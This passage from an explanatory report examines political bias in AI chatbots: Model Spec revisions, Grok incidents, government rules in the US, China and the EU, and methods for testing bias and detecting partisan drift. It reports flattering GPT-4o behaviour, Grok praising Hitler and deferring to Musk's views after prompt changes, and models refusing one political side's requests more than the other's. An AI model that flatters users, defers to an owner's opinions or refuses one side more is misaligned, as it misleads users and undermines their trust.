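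Other revisions had little effect on political answers. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed its highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System", but the objectivity rule stayed at the level that users can override. The October and December 2025 updates included copy edits. A long list of revisions can therefore make the political rules seem less stable than they were.

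The written rules also don't show every change in a model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited this. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Flattery is a problem on political topics because a flattering model tends to agree with the user's existing beliefs.

### The words "politically unbiased"

In January 2025, OpenAI removed a statement on political neutrality from a different document, its "economic blueprint" for American AI policy. The first draft said that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default", but the version of January 13, a week before Trump's inauguration, did not. Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025) credits TechCrunch with noticing the deletion.

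OpenAI said it had wanted to "streamline" the document and that other texts, including the Model Spec, already covered objectivity. The 2024 draft of the Model Spec did have an objectivity rule. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) also says the company would keep updating the blueprint. But deleting one short sentence doesn't streamline the document much, and "unbiased" and "objective" mean slightly different things. A politically unbiased model treats the parties fairly, while an objective one follows the evidence even when it favors one party.

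The deletion did not change how any model behaved, because the blueprint was a lobbying document, not a set of instructions for models. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to please Trump. His allies were demanding less political bias in chatbots, so a company that wanted their approval had reason to keep the sentence. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a promise that critics could test, or an editor may simply have cut it.

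### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic published its approach to political bias in November 2025. Since early 2024, it had trained Claude to give answers that would not identify it as liberal or conservative. It had also added instructions on political balance to Claude's system prompt, which it publishes with dates.

In the same statement, Anthropic published test scores for six models. It gave them 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for similar help from opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. All these models are now old. The small differences at the top mean little, though Anthropic did report that two competitors scored higher than its own models.

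Anthropic had a political reason to publish when it did. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had attacked the company over its support for regulation, and its chief executive had publicly denied that Claude was unusually biased. The training began long before that dispute, so the pressure may better explain why Anthropic published the rule than why it adopted it.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 comes close to an epistemic criterion. It says Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but should state the answer plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it.

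Meta was more open about which way it was moving. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove this bias. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, compared with 7 percent for an earlier Llama model. But Llama 4 then came last in Anthropic's test, so a model can answer nearly every political question and still help one side more than the other.

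Microsoft took a different course in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct before using it in training. Microsoft plans to revise the draft and use the new version to guide development from 2027, so people can object to a rule before any model has learned it. The draft's central rules are about human control. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

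### What users found in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok also answers questions publicly on X, which Elon Musk owns along with xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction would have turned a factual question into a loyalty test, because Grok had to reject a source for its conclusion before considering its evidence.

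On May 14, 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt early that morning. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of every change and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

The published prompts let outsiders see in early July that xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that it could substantiate them. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders could also see that xAI deleted the instruction that day.

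But publication didn't reveal everything. xAI later blamed the antisemitic posts on old instructions in a separate piece of code. The instructions, which were active for 16 hours, encouraged Grok to offend politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. After xAI released Grok 4 that week, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

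On July 10, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that after the July changes, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left.

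These incidents help readers interpret Timoneda's later comparison, in which Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strong liberals but kept agreeing with strong conservatives. A published prompt can rule out some explanations for such a shift, but not a change in training, which wouldn't appear in the prompt.

### How the US government applied pressure

Republican officials began pressing AI companies before the White House issued any rules. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*, a repost of a news report, notes that Musk and Sacks had accused chatbots of censoring conservatives, and that Sacks had called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke". In March 2025, House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan asked 16 technology companies for records of any contact with the Biden administration about censoring AI.

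In July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might violate consumer protection law. Bailey was partly right to object, because how to rank presidents is contested, and under OpenAI's own rule, ChatGPT should have described the arguments without choosing an order. But a prosecutor who threatens a company over an unflattering opinion of the president gives it a strong reason to favor that president.

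On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It sets out two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy.

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not distort answers in favor of ideological dogmas. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

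Most developers could accept nearly all of this, and truth-seeking resembles OpenAI's own rule for factual questions. But the only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as parts of that dogma. Whether racism is built into American institutions is partly a question for research and partly a dispute about definitions. By listing systemic racism as part of a dogma, the government adopted one party's answer to that question in a document about neutrality.

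The order's complaints had some basis. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Vikings, popes and American founders, and Google admitted the mistake and paused the feature. The order also mentions a model that refused to approve of misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The October 2025 Model Spec includes almost the same question, whether misgendering would be acceptable in such a case, with "Yes" as the only acceptable answer. Conservatives had been using this question to mock chatbots since 2024, so OpenAI had evidently been listening to them, although almost anyone would answer "Yes".

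The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. They must collect at least the following from each vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- documents describing the model, the system or its data
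- instructions and other help for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of bias tests, but it should generally not demand the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and the agency cancels the contract, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

The order accepts published specifications and system prompts as ways to disclose a model's built-in judgments, which gives companies a reason to be open about them. People can support that part even if they oppose the rest. The budget office did not set a passing score or choose a standard test, so each agency has to decide what counts as a violation.

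Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause that included the principles. There is little public evidence of enforcement since then, and no well-known case in which an agency dropped a model because its answers were too partisan. The rules have mainly produced paperwork so far, but a company can change its product to avoid a dispute without anyone outside knowing.

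The principles could conflict with the government's own positions, for example on vaccines. If a federal health worker asks a model whether vaccines cause autism and it answers no, a scientist would call that truth-seeking. An official who relied on the CDC's rewritten web page could argue that the model had failed to acknowledge uncertainty, and the order doesn't specify which of them is right.

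The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that ordinary people use, and it expresses reluctance to interfere with the private market. In practice, it is hard to keep government and public chatbots separate, because training a separate model for the government is expensive. A company could instead add a special system prompt for federal customers, but this would not remove everything the model had learned. The government can usually choose what it buys, but it would face First Amendment limits if it used contracts to control what companies tell the public. In 2024, the Supreme Court warned against laws that try to rebalance private speech.

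### China and the European Union

China's rules apply to almost any chatbot offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that undermines state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard from 2024 explains how to test which questions a model refuses. The provider prepares two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything political.

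China's rules are much more exact than the American guidance, and it is easy to grade answers against them. But the answer counted as correct depends on what the Communist Party currently permits, so it can change even if historians have found nothing new. Neither country's rules depend on whether informed people can reasonably disagree. China's apply to everyone's chatbots, while the American order applies to government purchases.

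The European Union has no general rule that a chatbot must be politically neutral. Its AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An ordinary chatbot that explains party platforms is not usually in this category. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation among them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate.

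These duties concern what a company checks and what damage its system might do, and leave the content of most answers to the company. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar approach before the national election of October 2025. It tested four chatbots as voting advisers and found that in 56 percent of cases they put one of the same two parties first, either a far-right party or a left-wing one, whatever the imaginary voter's views. It then warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, but did not prescribe what a chatbot should say about either party.

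The European approach leaves more room for mistakes, since a company can do a careful risk assessment and still misclassify a question. But a new government in Brussels or The Hague can't make an answer wrong just by disagreeing with the previous government.

National laws can still change a chatbot's answers. Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, adaptations to local markets generally cannot override the company's more important rules, except to comply with the law. The company promises further transparency when local law leads it to change a model's behavior significantly. Without that disclosure, a user could easily mistake a legal restriction for a neutral answer.

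### Correction, accommodation or ordinary improvement

Developers may have changed their rules because their models leaned left, and there is good evidence that they did. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased. A company with these results would have had a reason to change its rules no matter who was president.

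The results measure perception, though, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if one party rejects the facts. Correcting slant is therefore a good reason to change how a model discusses taxes or immigration, but not to make it less certain about who won the 2020 presidential election.

The case that OpenAI was accommodating the new administration depends mostly on timing and language. OpenAI announced its commitment to "intellectual freedom" 23 days after Trump signed his order on free speech and censorship. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, another repost, suggests that the company may have wanted to please the administration, but also describes a broader shift in Silicon Valley. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports that OpenAI denied any political motive, but that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, suspected the company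 was trying to impress the new government.

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for a dollar each, hoping to win them as long-term customers. OpenAI also lists its legal, communications and global affairs teams among the many groups that comment on the Model Spec, so people whose job is to deal with governments can influence the text. This doesn't prove that they weakened a rule, and a company should consult its lawyers when it writes rules on elections.

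Much of the February 2025 policy predated Trump's victory. The 2024 draft already had the objectivity rule, and its sample answers showed the model writing an argument in favor of Stalin's leadership at a user's request. Users had complained for years about chatbots that lectured them or refused harmless requests, many of which had nothing to do with politics. Fewer refusals make a product more useful and easier to sell. OpenAI said in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published eight days before the order on "woke AI", that it had spent several months meeting users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum and was developing new tests for bias.

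OpenAI probably made most of its rule changes as ordinary improvements and to correct a real political lean, while the politics of 2025 probably affected when it made them and how it advertised them. The strongest evidence that it did not accommodate the government more deeply is that the October 2025 text still instructs the model to follow the evidence on factual questions, at a time when the President disputed the 2020 election result and his health secretary disputed vaccine research. Grok's changes, by contrast, often followed personal complaints by its owner, Elon Musk, so his opinions explain them better than market demand or a wish to please the government.

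The public repository shows when OpenAI published a change but not who first asked for it or why, so better evidence would come from inside the companies. If employees proposed the February 2025 changes before the November 2024 election, accommodation could not have been the original motive.

Answers to the same questions from before and after each revision would also help researchers tell why a company made changes, but few people saved them in 2024. A company correcting a political lean should change only the slanted answers, including any that leaned right, and stop once they are balanced. A company accommodating the party in power would also soften facts that embarrass that party, while leaving comparable facts about its opponents alone. Ordinary product improvement should reduce refusals on cooking, medicine and fiction about as much as on politics.

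A change of administration would be another test of developers' motives. The Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 can hold hearings, but the executive branch still handles government purchasing. If a Democrat becomes president in January 2029 and developers then start emphasizing the dangers of misinformation again without any new research, it will be hard to believe that they were only correcting a political lean in 2025.

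## How can a developer tell that an issue is turning partisan?

A developer can tell that an issue is turning partisan by watching politicians, who often divide over an issue before the public does, and then checking polls, political language and its own model's answers. This works better than waiting for complaints, which arrive late and come mostly from the people with the most power to complain.

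### Leaders first, then voters

Most political issues interest only specialists and the people directly affected. In Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, the two political scientists explain how a few of these issues come to divide the parties:

1. Politicians in the two parties take visibly different positions.
2. Voters notice the difference.
3. Voters with strong views on the issue warm to one party and cool toward the other.
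4. Some of them change parties, and new voters choose a party partly on this issue, so the parties' supporters divide too.

Their example is racial desegregation. They scored votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and found that Republicans were the more liberal party on race at the start of the period, but Democrats were by the end. The parties in Congress started to move after the 1958 elections. In 1960 a survey asked which party was more likely to make sure Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23 percent of voters named the Democrats, 21 percent named the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart only shortly before the 1964 election, so someone following the votes in Congress would have had several years' notice.

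That is only one issue in one period, and it was chosen because it transformed the parties. Carmines and Stimson presume that voters often react only briefly when politicians divide over a new issue, and that the link between issue and party often fades as quickly as it formed. A developer who watches politicians will therefore get early warnings, but many will be false alarms.

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller explained why voters follow political leaders. Most people don't study issues for themselves, so they pick up arguments from politicians and commentators and tend to accept those from their own side. People who follow politics closely mostly accept the shared message when leaders agree, whatever their own party, but divide along party lines when leaders split.

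Zaller later cautioned that politicians often try to anticipate what voters will want. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls did not show that they cared that deeply. The political scientist Neil O'Brian went further in an interview with the Niskanen Center, arguing that ordinary people's views on several issues clustered together before politicians took the consistently opposed positions common today. If he is right, a developer should also check whether opinions on an issue that gets little attention are starting to line up with opinions on prominent ones, such as abortion or guns.

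A partisan gap can open even when no one changes their mind about the issue. For example, two parties might each have 100 supporters, 80 of whom favor school vaccine requirements. If 15 opponents of the requirements move from Party A to Party B, and 15 people who favor them move the other way, support becomes 95 percent in Party A and 65 percent in Party B. Political scientists call this sorting. Levendusky (2010) argues that polarized leaders make an ordinary voter's opinions more consistent with one another, and considers this good for democracy.

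### What moved first on vaccines

State legislators divided over childhood vaccines before the public did. *Creighton University research shows fast-growing political divide over childhood vaccine policies* (Gonzalez, 2022) describes a study, led by the sociologist Kevin Estep, of about 1,500 state bills and 230 votes. Around 2010, party was a weak predictor of how legislators voted on vaccine policy. By 2019 and 2020, legislators voted along party lines on vaccine bills more than they had on abortion bills in 2011 and 2012.

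Estep identifies two turning points. After a measles outbreak linked to Disneyland in 2015, California tightened its vaccine exemptions, and critics accused the Democratic state of overreach. Measles outbreaks in 2019 then forced other legislatures to choose between public health officials and parents who objected. Critics had mostly talked about safety in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but they turned to civil liberties and parental rights as evidence of vaccine safety accumulated. This shift was an early warning because a dispute about rights fits existing party divisions much better than a dispute about side effects.

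The public had barely divided along party lines by then. Pew's partisan gap on school vaccine requirements was only 7 points in October 2019, and Motta (2023), in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?*, notes that Democrats and Republicans vaccinated at roughly equal rates before the pandemic. The pandemic may still be the main reason the public divided, but politicians had already taken sides when it began.

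Parents' behavior then split by party too. *Partisan differences in childhood measles vaccination and general refusals* (2026) matched medical records to party registration for 46,924 children whose parents were either all registered Democrats or all registered Republicans. The gap in vaccine refusals between the two groups reached 9.2 points among children born during the pandemic (95 percent confidence interval, 4.2 to 14.1).

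Legislatures are not a perfect guide, however. A 2020 study of 104 Texas vaccine bills from the previous decade concluded that legislators did not see vaccines as a partisan issue, according to Rice University's *Texas lawmakers see vaccine legislation as nonpartisan*. A developer who watched only Texas would have been reassured just before the issue became more partisan. The number of vaccine bills across all 50 states rose from 386 in 2019 to 1,154 in 2021, according to CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests*. Republicans sponsored 86 percent of the bills from 2021 to 2023 that would have weakened vaccination, Boston University reports.

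Research on the politicization of science suggests that open conflict between politicians directly causes some of the loss of public support for health measures. Engel-Rebitzer, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter*, cite an experiment in which people read a short news item about the HPV vaccine. Those whose version mentioned a political conflict were less likely to support requiring the vaccine. According to the review *Vaccine communication*, cues from leaders and the framing of news coverage during the pandemic led people to treat advice on masks and vaccines as a sign of political loyalty.

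### How large a change in a poll is real

Polls measure the partisan gap directly, but their estimates of changes in it are less precise than they look. Suppose two surveys each reach 450 supporters of each party, and about half of each group holds some view. The standard error of one party's share, the typical error from random sampling, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 450, or about 2.4 points. The change in the gap depends on four such shares, two from each survey. Four independent errors of equal size combine to twice the size of one, so the standard error of the change is about 4.7 points.

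Pollsters usually call a change real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points here. A smaller change could easily be noise. If support is near 80 percent in both parties, the threshold falls to about 7 points, because percentages far from 50 vary less from sample to sample.

Those figures assume simple random samples. Pollsters give some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population, which usually increases the error. KFF's party figures from January 2026 each had a margin of error of six points, so the gap between the parties would have to change by about 12 points between two such surveys to exceed the margin of error for that change.

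The 3-point rise in Pew's gap between 2016 and 2019 was therefore very hard to detect. Even before weighting, a developer would have needed about 2,500 supporters of each party in each survey to tell it from noise. The 21-point rise by March 2023 was unmistakable, but by then the shift had already happened.

Tracking many questions also produces false alarms. If a developer follows 100 questions and opinion doesn't move on any of them, about five will still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level, and about half of these will be widening gaps. The simplest check is a second survey with the same wording. A different pollster's question is a poor substitute, because differences in wording can produce gaps as large as the change the developer is looking for.

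### Guessing a party from one phrase

Politicians talk every day, so their language can reveal a division between surveys. The standard measure comes from Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*. An observer who knows how often each party uses each phrase hears one phrase from an unknown speaker, having started with no idea of the speaker's party. The measure is the probability that the observer can then expect to give to the speaker's true party:

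*partisanship = ½ × sum of (Republicans' use of each phrase × probability that its speaker is Republican) + ½ × sum of (Democrats' use of each phrase × probability that its speaker is Democratic)*

Suppose politicians have only two phrases for the same school rule, "vaccine mandate" and "vaccine requirement". Republicans say "mandate" 60 percent of the time and "requirement" 40 percent, and Democrats do the reverse. An observer gives a 0.6 probability to the speaker being Republican after hearing "mandate", and 0.4 after hearing "requirement". If the speaker is a Republican, the average probability the observer gives to the right party is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and it is the same for a Democrat.

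If one party splits 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When both parties talk identically, it is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A 60-40 split scores only 0.52, although someone who always bet on the likelier party would win 60 percent of the time. The score is lower because it reflects how confident the observer should be, which is not very confident with a split that close to even.

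Gentzkow and colleagues applied this to speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. For a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases, the probability was 54 percent in 1873–1875, 57 percent in 1989–1990, and 73 percent by 2007–2009. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same subject, such as "death tax" and "estate tax".

Small samples can badly distort the measure. If only one legislator uses a phrase in a given month, the phrase looks completely partisan, whoever that legislator is. With methods that ignored this bias, speech in Congress appeared no more partisan in recent years than in the past. A developer can reduce the bias by judging each speaker's phrases using only other people's speeches. Another check is to shuffle the party labels at random and repeat the calculation. If the result is well above 0.5, the method is overstating partisanship.

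For some subjects that later caused trouble, an early sign was that one party used a related phrase much more than the other. In 2015 and 2016, Democrats in Congress used "public health" about 83 times per 100,000 phrases and Republicans about 24 times. For phrases built on "voting rights", the figures were 62 and 2. Neither result proves that the words had become partisan, because Democrats may simply have discussed these subjects more. The party that uses a phrase more can also change. "American people" was more typical of Democrats in 2007–2008 and of Republicans in 2015–2016, so a developer can't compile a list of partisan words once and keep using it.

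Social media allows faster measurement. *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019) applied the same measure to tweets about 21 mass shootings. Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues used a simpler measure on 14,519 tweets about vaccines that state and federal legislators posted between February and December 2020. They added up the differences in how much attention each party gave to each topic, and found that the parties moved apart for most of that period.

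The tweets were misleading about which party would favor the vaccine, though. Republicans gave 12.3 percent of their attention to the success of Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's program to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 2.4 percent for Democrats, and typically wrote about "record time" and "innovation". Someone reading these tweets could easily have predicted that Republicans would become the more enthusiastic party about the vaccine. A language measure can show that the parties are separating, but people still have to read the text to learn what the parties disagree about.

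Television can mislead in a different way, because a drop in partisanship may be temporary. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used a language model to rate 408,464 news episodes from 2013 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, all the cable channels became more neutral, but they were partisan again by mid-year. A developer who checked in March might have concluded that the pandemic was bringing the parties together.

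MSNBC and CNN also moved left under Republican presidents and back toward the center under Democratic ones, while Fox News moved further right after every election. A change in tone may therefore reflect who is president more than anything new about the issue. The ratings are also limited because a model's training determines which language it rates as neutral. Dutta and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the ratings with ratings by trained people and repeating the main analysis with four other models.

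### Testing the model with paired prompts

Polls and speeches show whether an issue has become more partisan. To test whether the model treats the two sides equally, developers mostly use paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in their political side. One might ask for an essay in favor of school vaccine requirements, and the other for an essay against them. A grader, usually another language model, then compares the answers for detail, quality and willingness to help.

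Developers need to count refusals separately for each side, because the overall rate can hide a difference between them. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests from the left and the right, and declines 5 percent of those from the left and 35 percent of those from the right. Its overall refusal rate is 20 percent, the same as for a model that declines 20 percent of both.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as gun control and gun rights to measure two kinds of consistency. Sentiment consistency is high when the model uses a similar tone and framing for both sides, and helpfulness consistency is high when it gives both sides substantial help. The researchers also ran Anthropic's paired-prompt test of even-handedness.

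| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) | Even-handedness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

GPT-5.5 looks fair by one test and quite biased by another. It wrote a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it first refused and then offered a more careful critique. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". A developer should therefore look mainly for changes on the same test rather than for a score that proves neutrality.

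Grok is an example of such a change. Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96 percent for even-handedness in November 2025, 43 points above Grok 4.3's later score. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because the two tests used different graders, but a harsher grader probably doesn't explain it, since GPT-5 scored 89 percent on the first test and GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on the second. Grok 4.3 also treated liberals and conservatives differently in Timoneda's conversations with randomly assigned users.

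A model can get a good sentiment score by hedging every answer until it is useless, or a good helpfulness score by writing propaganda for whoever asks. Using both measures of consistency prevents this. Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's published instructions on political balance made Claude's tone more consistent but its help less consistent, by about the same amount.

### OpenAI's test of October 2025

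OpenAI uses single prompts instead of comparing pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded every answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
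- giving the model's own political opinion
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, more on charged ones, and the most on charged liberal ones. When they failed, they usually gave an opinion, covered only one side or amplified the user's anger, and they rarely refused to answer.

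OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework and code. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. A rate among political answers, broken down by topic, would be much more useful for tracking drift.

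OpenAI also excluded answers that depend on web search from the test, because separate systems find and choose the sources. But search is how a model would find a rewritten page on a government website.

### Why a fixed test goes out of date

OpenAI took its topics from the parties' platforms and from prominent cultural disputes. This is a reasonable way to find existing divisions but a poor way to find new ones, because the parties normally write a platform only every four years. An issue that divides them soon after they write one may be missing from the test for a long time.

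Paired prompts also depend on someone's judgment about what is contested. Equal help for both sides is the right target for school vaccine requirements, but it would reward false balance on the claim that vaccines cause autism. Whoever chooses the pairs makes this judgment before the test is run, so the test can't reveal a mistake in it.

Training can then build the test's assumptions into the model. To make the small model Qwen3-14B more consistent, Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. They gave Qwen the highest reward for tone when its own answer fell midway between the two. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, higher than any of the leading models they tested.

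They warn that if the anchors are systematically asymmetric, the model "inherits that asymmetry as its definition of 'balanced.'" They raise this as a possible flaw and don't report that their own anchors were slanted or outdated. But anchors that are fair when written could become lopsided later. For example, a typical conservative answer on school vaccines might have defended religious exemptions in 2019 but called for ending the requirements altogether by 2026. A model trained on the older anchors would treat "keep the requirements but allow exemptions" as close to the middle, and might leave out an argument that nearly half of Republicans now accept.

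Developers still need an unchanged set of questions to detect changes in the model, because new scores are comparable with old ones only if the test is the same. They also need a second set, which they update from current user questions and political debates, to detect changes in the debate itself.

### When AI judges disagree

A rule may also have become unclear if two graders read it differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had six language models label conversations as harassment, hate speech or nonviolent crime. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000 when given paragraph-long definitions. The leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000 when given long documents that settled many borderline cases. Berlin and Swanda treat each disagreement as a sign that the definition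 is incomplete and use it to find the passage to revise.

They didn't test political questions, but models that grade political answers have the same problem. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 checked a Claude model's grades on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only called the issue complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. Both models had the same instructions, which evidently didn't settle how much substance each side should get.

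A developer could have models from several companies classify user questions as settled or contested under its specification. If the models start to disagree about recent questions on vaccines, the developer should reread the rule that covers them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rule is fine, because the models may all have been trained on the same old text. A model that hasn't been updated will also probably classify the same question the same way, however much public opinion has changed. The developer therefore has to change either the questions or the models from time to time.

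### An illustrative trigger

No single signal is good enough, so a developer could combine them. The following trigger is only an illustration, with invented thresholds. It opens a review of a question if at least two of these things have happened since the last review:

- **Leaders:** prominent politicians in the two parties have taken opposing positions, or legislators have begun to vote along party lines.
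- **Polls:** the partisan gap on an identically worded question has widened by at least 10 points.
- **Language:** the parties' speech on the subject has become easier to tell apart, after correcting for chance.

The table applies it to the vaccine and election cases. "No data" means there is no suitable measurement here, not that no change was found.

| Question | Period | Leaders | Polls | Language | Review? |
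|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should schools require vaccines? | To October 2019 | Yes | No: gap up 3 points | No data | No |
| Should schools require vaccines? | To December 2020 | Yes | No new Pew survey | Yes | Yes |
| Will the coming election be fair? | April 2020 to August 2022 | Yes | No: gap up 6 points | No data | No |
| Did officials count the votes accurately? | November 2024 to November 2026 | Yes | Yes: gap up about 20 points | No data | Yes |

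On school vaccines, the trigger misses the division among legislators in 2019 but opens a review more than two years before Pew's 2023 poll found a 28-point gap. This slightly overstates the trigger's success, because most of the tweets in the language study were about COVID-19 and only 11.8 percent mentioned another infectious disease. A developer who counted only tweets about childhood vaccines might have had too few to notice anything, and would then have waited for the poll.

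The trigger works poorly for confidence in the fairness of coming elections. Between April 2020 and August 2022, the gap between the parties grew by only 6 points, but the more confident party became the less confident one, a swing of 64 points. A developer can catch this reversal by recording which party is more confident, but would also need to track each party separately to catch the later fall in Democrats' confidence, which nearly closed the gap.

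The last row is probably a false alarm. Republicans' trust in the vote count fell by about 30 points between Trump's victory in 2024 and the 2026 midterms. If Democrats' trust had stayed the same, the gap would have grown from 5 to 25 points. Much of that growth is the winner effect, and it may reverse after the next election. Comparing surveys only after elections that the same party won would prevent most of these false alarms, but the developer might have to wait years for a comparison.

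None of the three signals would have caught the CDC's new web page on autism, because the page changed without any vote, poll or speech. A developer whose specification names an authority should monitor that authority's guidance separately and open a review whenever it changes.

These tests also make the trigger look more reliable than it is, because anyone designing it today already knows how both cases turned out. On new issues, false alarms would probably outnumber correct ones. Suppose a developer tracks 100 questions, three of which turn partisan in a year. If the trigger catches two of the three and also goes off for 10 percent of the other 97, it will produce about 12 reviews, only two of them for questions that turned partisan.

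That is tolerable if a review takes a few people a day or two and the alarm changes nothing by itself. After the 2020 election, Trump's fraud claims and the collapse in Republican trust would have justified reviewing the AI's answer to "Who won?" The reviewers should have kept Biden as the answer and perhaps added an explanation of why the fraud claims failed.

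## How should the rules be versioned and revised?

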